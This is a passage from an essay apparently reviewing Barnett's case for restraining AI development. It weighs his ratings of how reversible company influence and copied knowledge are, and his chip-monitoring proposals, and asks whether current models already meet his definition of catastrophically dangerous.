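Barnett rates company influence as reversible. He expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to sway public opinion. Their leaders are also likely to believe in the benefits of AI, because people who do not are less likely to end up running such companies. This makes it harder to treat belief and commercial interest as separate explanations. Barnett also says that dependence and company influence make each other worse. A company with more users has more people to defend it, and it can use its greater influence to encourage governments and businesses to rely on it.

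If Barnett's ratings are right, new knowledge and copied models are more permanent obstacles to restraining AI than momentum in Hughes's sense. He rates both as almost impossible to reverse, but gives none of the political obstacles that rating. A government could compensate investors or help businesses adapt, but it could not make researchers forget an efficient training method.

However, the ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and he gives little argument for some of them. Company influence may last longer than "reversible" suggests. For example, the lead industry's main scientific authority went largely unchallenged for decades. Knowledge may also be less permanent than he thinks. In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on skills people learn through practice, so the world could lose some of its ability to build them if designers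 stopped working. This objection is weaker for AI because researchers can publish their methods as working code, but running a very large training project still takes practical experience.

Some of Barnett's recommendations could also strengthen the companies whose influence worries him. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from a few large cloud providers instead. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, but more customers would depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same monitoring system could help a government spy on researchers or favour domestic companies. Barnett says his policies would impose relatively small costs today, but he does not estimate them.

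He also argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. This is a reasonable argument for undemanding precautions such as counting chips, but a weaker one for demanding precautions, because it would apply equally well in any year and does not help governments estimate how much time they have left.

The most awkward objection concerns the models that Barnett would let people keep using. He counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop another that causes catastrophic harm. METR's researchers said in November that they believed AI itself had caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's development. If today's models already help that much, some may meet Barnett's definition, or soon will. Governments would then have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how companies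 train new ones.
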